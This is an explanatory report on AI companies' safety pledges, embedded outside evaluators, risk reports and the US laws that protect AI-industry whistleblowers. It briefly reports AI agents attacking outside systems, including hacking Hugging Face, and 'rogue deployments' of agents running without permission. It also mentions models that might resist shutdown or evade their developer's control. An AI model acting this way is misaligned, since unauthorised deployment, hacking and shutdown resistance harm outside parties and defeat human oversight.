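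These assessors will be able to talk to OpenAI's researchers, but they may not be able to publish what they hear. Apollo says it cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule could prevent Apollo from publishing false rumours, but it also means that an employee who has only her word to support a warning cannot count on an assessor to make it public. Wang has said she worries that staff will be too afraid to tell the auditors "what's really going on".

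The researchers could seek the evidence by suing, since American courts can order an employer to hand over documents and its managers to testify under oath. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, has sued in California over his dismissal. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns about its Grok chatbot to the company's leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Balesni, Korbak and Wang are not known to have filed a lawsuit or a formal retaliation complaint.

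## Companies' pledges to report their own risks

AI companies have also promised to report the risks of their models. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Apple joined them in July 2024, according to a White House fact sheet (2024).

In one of the eight promises, the companies committed to publishing reports on their models. They said they would describe a model's abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety test results and risks to society. They also agreed to share information about dangerous abilities with each other and with governments.

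At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks that explain how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. They also promised to tell the public how they were applying these frameworks, unless that would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. Before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025, Anthropic counted more than 16 companies with such commitments. METR's *Updates* page names eight that had published a framework by then, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

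Companies had a mixed record on an earlier promise to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the institute access by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any before then.

### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which it split into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. The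 researchers did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which it also has a commercial reason to advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. OpenAI received no credit for reporting its model's limitations or appropriate uses.

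The scores are better evidence of what companies disclose than of how safely they behave, because a company can score zero either by breaking a commitment or by keeping its compliance private. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but some may have kept their security measures private to avoid helping thieves. Secrecy does not excuse a zero on the public reporting commitment, since a company that promised to publish something and did not has broken its promise.

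Some scores are also generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they had no models that produced them.

It is also unclear whether the pledges changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. But the members include the largest developers, which might have published just as much without a pledge. None of the 30 indicators covers whether staff are free to raise concerns, so OpenAI could rank first even though its exit agreements were exposed during the period assessed.

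Wang and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review. Its author put questions to the seven original signatories, and six replied. Like Wang and colleagues, she found more progress on technical measures, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, than on public reporting.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic made a more detailed promise in February 2026, when it published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It undertook to publish a risk report every three to six months. A system card usually describes one model, whereas Anthropic intends these reports to assess the overall risk from its models. In each report, it promises to cover:

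- how its models could cause a catastrophe, and the test results that bear on each danger
- its safeguards and how well they work
- the risk that remains, and whether the benefits justify it
- significant changes to its safeguards since the last report

If Anthropic decides that the AI industry as a whole is creating a high risk, but continues its work partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

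The reports also cover some internal models, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Such reporting could reveal dangers that outsiders would otherwise learn about only from staff, but Anthropic decides which models qualify.

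Anthropic can remove trade secrets and other sensitive material from the public version, but must say that it has done so. It relies partly on employees to notice if it removes too much. At least 200 of them receive the full report, and other staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Before July 2026, Anthropic had promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some information had become highly sensitive and the company was growing. The change may be sensible for security, but it means fewer people can check the public version against the full report.

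Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. An employee who had read the full report could therefore say publicly that the published version understated the risk, but her duty of confidentiality would probably still stop her from revealing the omitted evidence.

An outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and its redactions prevent outsiders from judging the company's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review.

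METR reviewed the first report's section on automated research and development, although Anthropic did not think the model had crossed the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, but still found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

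The review shows that an outsider with Anthropic's permission can publish serious criticism of the company. However, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, so a critical review does not by itself stop a model's release. METR also reviewed two sections of the August report and published its findings in October and November.

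### A conditional promise to pause

Version 3 also weakened Anthropic's promise to stop when it could not make a model safe enough. In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

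Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it coincides with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
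| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has not promised to delay if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to its managers when they would be under the most pressure to continue.

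Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, because one company's pause may not make the world safer if a more careless competitor takes its place. But every leading developer could use the same argument to continue. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the unconditional promise before competition had tested it.

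### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but made no similar commitment, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

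Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. The joint group gives Accenture a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

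METR is more independent. It does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although AI companies give it access to their models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Bank examiners, however, do not need the bank's permission to work on site.

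The agreements that OpenAI signed in November with METR and three other assessors are narrower than METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate topic for each; METR starts with one large training run |
| Time | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |
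| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on the same risks | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance |
| What they cannot see | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Apollo will publish two reports, with possible redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

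The restriction on talking to staff matters most for whistleblowing. An OpenAI employee who thinks her managers misdescribed a test cannot have a substantive private conversation with Apollo unless OpenAI has already approved her. After the October dismissals, she might also be afraid to ask for approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. She wants evaluators to interview staff because "they tell you what you're missing".

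OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance. The programme may therefore improve, but it does not yet provide the "employee-like access" Altman promised. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

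Even unrestricted access would not make every finding reliable. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model outside the settings it was tested in. Access to staff and internal records can still help evaluators find out which tests a company has left out.

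### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

They agreed that each company would have four layers of control:

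- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives reports from the internal teams and outside auditors

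Trump described the accord as morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legal duties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method. They plan to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

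The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. None of the quoted terms mentions whistleblowing, retaliation or employees' freedom to speak. A member of the internal team could take a concern to the board committee as part of her job, but an engineer elsewhere in the company gets no new channel, and neither gets any protection if her manager punishes her.

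The quoted terms also do not require a company to publish its auditor's findings. In that respect, the accord is weaker than the White House commitments of 2023, in which companies promised public reports. According to ITPro, OpenAI has said its work with the four assessors supports its commitments under the accord. That claim is easier to defend than a claim that the work fulfils Altman's pledge, because the accord requires independent assessment but not employee-like access.

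### When keeping a pledge is expensive

Companies can act on a pledge much faster than legislators can pass a law. METR's researchers were working at Anthropic about a month after Amodei's essay. Lau and colleagues reported that in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Voluntary cooperation can also produce detailed information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its previous evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. It published this warning in May, two months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The companies' cooperation helped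 METR identify a serious risk, but did not oblige the companies to fix it.

Companies can also revise their pledges as they learn. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for revealing a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The new deadline may well have been more sensible, but Anthropic was free to set it for itself after missing the old one.

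The case against pledges is that companies may abandon them when competition makes them hard to keep. Anthropic's change to its pause commitment is the best example, because the company gave competition as its reason. OpenAI's narrower access for evaluators is weaker evidence. It cited security, confidentiality and the lack of standards, although its concern about confidentiality may partly be about keeping secrets from competitors.

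Companies do sometimes accept large costs without a legal order. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of safety concerns. These decisions followed embarrassing disclosures about its agents' attacks on outside systems, so they show that public pressure can work, at least for a time. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a competitor were about to overtake it and nobody outside the company knew about the danger.

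Companies could reduce the pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but that carries legal risk. Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, now also called SpaceXAI, alleging that they broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

Anthropic does not think voluntary transparency is enough, and around the Paris summit it called on governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans. In June 2026 Amodei went further and proposed compulsory testing by outside experts, with a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. Anthropic could benefit from rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to afford. But its proposal also addresses the problem it cited when it weakened its pause commitment, because if a rule binding on all developers required a company to stop, its competitors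 would have to stop too.

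## How existing law can hold a company to its promise

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco publishes a policy that reads, "We will not punish staff who criticise our safety work in good faith." One of its researchers writes a blog post arguing that the newest model has weak safeguards. She reveals no secrets, but the company dismisses her. California's AI statute protects reports to officials and certain colleagues, so it would not cover a blog post. She would have to rely on laws made for other purposes, and most of them cover only part of what the company promised.

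### Contract and promissory estoppel

The researcher could claim that the company broke a contract. Her employment agreement probably lets the company dismiss her at will, so she would have to argue that the policy limited that right. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that personnel policies can form part of an implied contract. Judges must consider a handbook's disclaimer that it is not a contract, but the disclaimer does not automatically defeat such a claim. The court also said that an at-will term in an agreement the employee signed will usually prevail over an implied promise.

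An employee would have a much better case if the company's promise were in her signed agreement. In 2024, Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, told TechTarget that she wanted technology employers to make "contractual commitments to zero-tolerance for retaliation".

An employer can also withdraw a policy. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised to find other jobs for managers whose positions it cut, unless a change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits. An AI company could probably withdraw a promise on employee speech in the same way. It would have more trouble justifying dismissing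 a researcher for something they posted while the promise was in force.

Some companies have internal rules for changing their policies. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Obsolete asked Anthropic what a commitment meant if the company could walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson answered that Anthropic had a defined process for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires board approval. Board approval may prevent hasty changes, but it does not give employees a veto.

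If the researcher has no contract claim, she might try promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it. She must show that the promise was clear, that the company should have expected her to rely on it, and that she reasonably did so and suffered a loss as a result.

Dan Cohen won a case of this kind in Minnesota. During the 1982 election campaign, he gave two newspapers court records about a rival candidate after their reporters promised him anonymity. The papers named him anyway, and he lost his job the same day. The state's Supreme Court found no contract, but in 1992 it upheld $200,000 in damages under promissory estoppel. An employee might make a similar argument if her company promised her anonymity on its reporting line and then revealed her name.

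Vague promises are much harder to enforce. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "no hard commitments", according to GovAI, so an employee could hardly claim she took them as guarantees. By contrast, OpenAI's 2024 memo made former employees a definite promise not to cancel their vested equity, and OpenAI could foresee that some of them would speak more freely because of it.

If the researcher proved a breach of contract, a court would normally award her lost earnings. It could not add punitive damages and would be unlikely to order the company to rehire her. Many employment contracts also require private arbitration, so the public might never learn what happened.

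### When a published policy is untrue

A company that publishes a false policy may be deceiving people, even if nobody could enforce the policy as a contract. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. To enforce this ban, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency has often used the ban against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

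A policy on employee speech would be a less familiar case. The company could argue that customers do not choose a chatbot by how its maker treats critics. The FTC might reply that customers trust a company's safety claims more if they think its staff are free to contradict them. The FTC could also argue that the company misled its workers. In 2021 Amazon paid $61.7 million to settle FTC charges that it had kept some of its delivery drivers' tips after promising them the full amount. The agency could calculate what those drivers had lost, but a loss would be harder to establish for staff who kept quiet because they distrusted a policy.

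Only the FTC can bring a case under this part of the Act, so the researcher could complain to the agency but not sue. A case usually ends in an order to stop the deception, with fines if the company disobeys.

More claimants can use California's unfair competition law. Attorney General Rob Bonta and some local prosecutors can seek court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and Bonta is already using the law against OpenAI. Private claimants can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and they can recover only what the company took from them. An employee who forfeited vested equity might get it back, but the dismissed researcher could not use this law to claim her future salary.

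The activist Marc Kasky used the law to sue Nike in 1998, alleging that the company had falsely denied in public that workers in its overseas factories were mistreated. The California Supreme Court held in 2002 that such statements could be commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. Nike settled the next year, before any court had decided whether its statements were true. The ruling suggests that a company can mislead consumers by lying about how it treats workers. However, California's voters narrowed the law in 2004, and Kasky could not bring the same case today because he claimed no loss of his own.

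Both laws are easier to use against a false statement of fact than against a broken promise. Anthropic, for example, has a web page describing how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. If a company claimed on such a page that staff could report anonymously when they could not, a prosecutor could point to a specific falsehood. Deception is much harder to prove when a company made a promise sincerely and later announced that it would no longer keep it.

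### SEC Rule 21F-17

The SEC has repeatedly penalised companies for gag clauses, but only where the clauses could discourage people from talking to the SEC. Its Rule 21F-17 (*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, eCFR) begins "No person may take any action to impede" such communication. A company can break the rule by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies, so whistleblowers could invoke it against OpenAI in their 2024 complaint.

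Monolith Resources, a private clean-technology company in Nebraska with 236 employees, is an example of how the rule works. From February 2020 to March 2023, Monolith had some departing staff sign separation agreements that left them free to file complaints with government agencies and take part in investigations. But the agreements also had them give up any right to money that an agency might award, according to a term quoted in *Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023), a note from the law firm Wiley.

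The SEC objected to this waiver because the agency relies on awards to encourage people to report. A successful whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected when the penalties exceed $1 million, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The SEC found a violation based on the waiver's wording alone. Only 22 of Monolith's agreements contained the waiver, and the agency had no evidence that the company had enforced it or that it had stopped anyone from reporting.

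Monolith settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $225,000 and agreed not to break the rule again. In setting the penalty, the SEC (2023) considered that Monolith had told former employees they could still collect awards.

A leading AI company would barely notice a $225,000 penalty. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so the company took in that amount in less than two minutes on average. The SEC can impose larger penalties, and the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023 over its employee agreements. But for most companies, the order to change their contracts probably matters more than the penalty.

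It is unclear how actively the SEC will enforce the rule. In March 2026 Debevoise wrote that the agency had given such cases less emphasis under the Trump administration. Two months later the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over a similar waiver, which about 148 departing employees had signed, or roughly $1,000 per employee (*In re Foot Locker*, 2026). Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) interprets the case as a sign of continuity, though one small settlement is weak evidence of that. Foot Locker had removed the waiver before the SEC contacted it, so the case does show that a company that corrects its contracts can still be fined for the old ones.

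Companies have settled all of these cases, so no court has ruled on whether such wording impedes whistleblowers. The rule would also not help the researcher with the blog post, because she never approached the SEC. Even if she had, she would have needed to report a possible violation of securities law, and a dangerous model is not by itself a violation.

### What changes when a company lists its shares

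Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, had gone public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Trevor Murray used against UBS, protects a company's US staff once the company lists its shares. According to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, the Act also covers subsidiaries that a listed company includes in its consolidated accounts. It can therefore protect the US staff of Google DeepMind, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet.

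An employee has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. If the department has not decided within 180 days of her filing, she can go to federal court. If she wins, she can get her job back, with lost pay and interest. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1514A* adds that she cannot sign these rights away and that an earlier arbitration agreement cannot keep her out of court.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud or violations of SEC rules, according to the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*. They must report to a supervisor, a federal agency, or Congress, among others, and reports to a newspaper are not protected. To be protected when reporting a dangerous model, an employee would have to connect the danger to something the company told investors.

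Listing gives her more statements to check. More than a quarter of Anthropic's 335-page share prospectus describes risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that models might "resist shutdown" and that new ones could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. These warnings also protect the company, because investors cannot easily complain that it hid a danger it had described. But a company can still mislead investors by presenting something as only a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 the federal appeals court for California and other western states let investors sue Alphabet on this theory, after Google discovered a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network and left it out of its financial filings.

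The Dodd-Frank Act protects employees of private companies too. It bars retaliation against people who give the SEC information about possible securities violations (SEC, 2011). An employee can sue for double her lost pay. The SEC can also bring a case itself, according to FindLaw's *Whistleblower status, award eligibility, confidentiality, and retaliation protections*. However, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager first, as most companies prefer, could lose her job before she qualifies for protection.

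A listing also weakens a company's power to pressure former employees by controlling whether they can sell their shares. While OpenAI remains private, it can decide which former employees may join its share sales, whereas Anthropic's former staff can sell on the open market once any waiting period ends. The Tech Portal reported that most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. The company still has leverage over anyone with unvested shares.

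### Labour law and gag clauses

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. In 2023 the board that enforces it ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer broke the law merely by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board had been more lenient in 2020. Presidents appoint its members, so its position may change again.

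The Act is unlikely to protect the researcher's blog post, because she acted alone and criticised a product. In 1953 the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes but did not mention their labour dispute with it. Several researchers who jointly objected to a gag clause in their contracts would have a better claim, because the clause is a term of their employment.

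The Act also excludes supervisors, including people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. A researcher who leads a team may therefore have no protection, although she is more likely than her junior colleagues to know why the company approved a launch. Employees who qualify have six months to file a charge with the board, whose general counsel decides whether to pursue it. Employees cannot sue under the Act themselves.

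Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code fills some of these gaps. It protects individuals as well as groups, and it has no exception for supervisors. It bars employers from making staff promise not to disclose information about working conditions, and from punishing those who disclose it, even to the press. But it does not permit staff to reveal trade secrets or other proprietary information, and it does not define "working conditions". The researcher could probably write that managers made her team work through the night before a launch. Her claim that the model has weak safeguards is about the product, so it would be harder to classify as information about working conditions.

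Staff can enforce section 232.5 by suing for penalties on the state's behalf and keeping a share. Google workers used this procedure to challenge the company's confidentiality rules as too broad. In 2020 a California appeals court rejected Google's argument that federal labour law displaced their claims.

A separate California law, in force since 2022, restricts non-disparagement terms that prevent staff from disclosing illegal acts in the workplace. It covers any conduct the employee reasonably believes is unlawful, so it could weaken a gag clause in an AI company's severance agreement. It does not protect criticism of decisions that are dangerous but lawful.

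Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Employees need only meet the contributing-factor test, the most favourable to them of the three tests of causation. Under a related provision, section 98.6, an employer that acts against them within 90 days of the report is presumed to have retaliated unless it can show otherwise. Employees can recover damages and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

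Section 1102.5 would not protect the researcher for her blog post, because she told the public and because weak safeguards are not necessarily illegal. She would have a better chance of protection if she told the attorney general that the company had lied to customers about those safeguards, since deceptive business practices are illegal. A published safety policy can therefore help staff even if they cannot enforce it, because they can report that it is false.

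Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company could use this exception if the employee's evidence included details of a model's design. The two sides would then argue about whether she had revealed a trade secret, as well as why she lost her job.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees a partial defence. It makes them immune from trade-secret claims when they confidentially report suspected illegality to an official or a lawyer. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they do not, they cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from an employee who was not given that notice.

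The immunity does not stop the company from firing her, and she may have to go through part of a lawsuit before she benefits from it. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case at the outset because there was not yet enough evidence that he qualified.

### Enforcement without a court

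Public pressure can work faster than any of these laws and can protect speech they don't cover. OpenAI withdrew its threat to vested equity a day after Vox exposed it. Nine days after two researchers made Google's lifetime ban public, the company told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave.

Wiblin thinks this pressure works partly because companies fear their own staff will decide that they are "the bad guys". Frontier developers compete for few researchers, who can resign or turn down a job much more easily than they can win a lawsuit. His recent example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. The bill would have limited states' power over AI companies. After critics attacked the leaked text, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to revise part of the bill. Wiblin thought the promised changes were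 too weak, because states would still be unable to halt a model's training or release.

Public pressure depends on someone finding out what a company has done. Vox needed leaked documents, and the DeepMind researchers had to criticise Google despite a contract that forbade it. A company that has never published its policy is also less likely to be embarrassed, because outsiders cannot compare its conduct with its promises.

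Staff have less power when jobs are scarce or when rivals have similar rules. A company may also decide that it can endure the criticism. OpenAI has not released its evidence against the three researchers it dismissed in October, despite weeks of press coverage and a letter from 20 members of Congress.

Investors have shown little sign of enforcing promises on employee speech. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares, and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly backed his comments, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic defended its testing and its safety policy. Two months later it still raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had originally sought. Investors may have valued the company's openness or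 simply ignored the warnings.

Anthropic's new shareholders would also struggle to force a change. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely. Shareholders can sell their shares or, if a false statement cost them money, sue. These options give a listed company a reason to describe its policies accurately but little reason to make them generous.

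| Route | Who can bring a claim | Possible result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The employee | Lost earnings | Disclaimers, at-will terms and the employer's right to change a policy |
| Promissory estoppel | A person who relied on the promise | Compensation for the loss | The promise must be clear and the reliance reasonable |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC | An order to stop, with fines for disobeying it | The deception must matter to consumers; employees cannot sue |
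| California's unfair competition law | Public prosecutors, or people who lost money or property | Court orders and return of what the company took; penalties for prosecutors | No damages for lost future pay |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | The SEC | Penalties and changes to contracts | Covers only communication with the SEC about securities violations |
| Dodd-Frank Act | The employee or the SEC | Reinstatement and double back pay | The employee must have reported to the SEC |
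| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their subsidiaries | Reinstatement and back pay | Covers fraud and SEC rules, not AI risk as such |
| National Labor Relations Act | The labour board, after a charge | Reinstatement, back pay and removal of unlawful terms | Excludes supervisors and most criticism of products |
| California Labor Code 232.5 | Employees, including on the state's behalf | Penalties and other relief | Covers working conditions, not proprietary information |
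| California Labor Code 1102.5 | The employee or the state | Damages, reinstatement and penalties | Requires a suspected legal violation; excludes reports to the press |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | An employee whom the company sues | Immunity from trade-secret claims | Does not prevent dismissal or cover public disclosure |
| Public pressure | Staff, journalists, job candidates and investors | A change of policy | Someone must expose the problem, and the company must care |

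## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating frontier AI developers. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to tell the state about serious incidents. The California and Illinois laws also protect some employees who report dangers. New York's AI law apparently does not, although the state's general whistleblower law covers more people than California's AI law does.

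Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

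### Who may report what under SB 53

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition clearly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities but not a salesperson. Many people fall in between, such as an engineer who trains models and occasionally helps the safety team. The definition sets no minimum share of the job that must concern these risks, so she could not be sure before reporting that the law protected her.

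A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals one of two things:

- What the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that danger stems from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated the duties that SB 53 places on companies.

She can therefore report a danger even if the company has broken no law, which California's general whistleblower statute does not allow. But the danger has to be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

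- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, the employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts. The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must report incidents there and members of the public may also do so. An employee with a choice would do better to go to the attorney general.

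SB 53 also lets covered employees use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. His office must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review. He may then forward the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 requires him to consider the company's trade secrets and cybersecurity before forwarding a report, but not the employee's identity.

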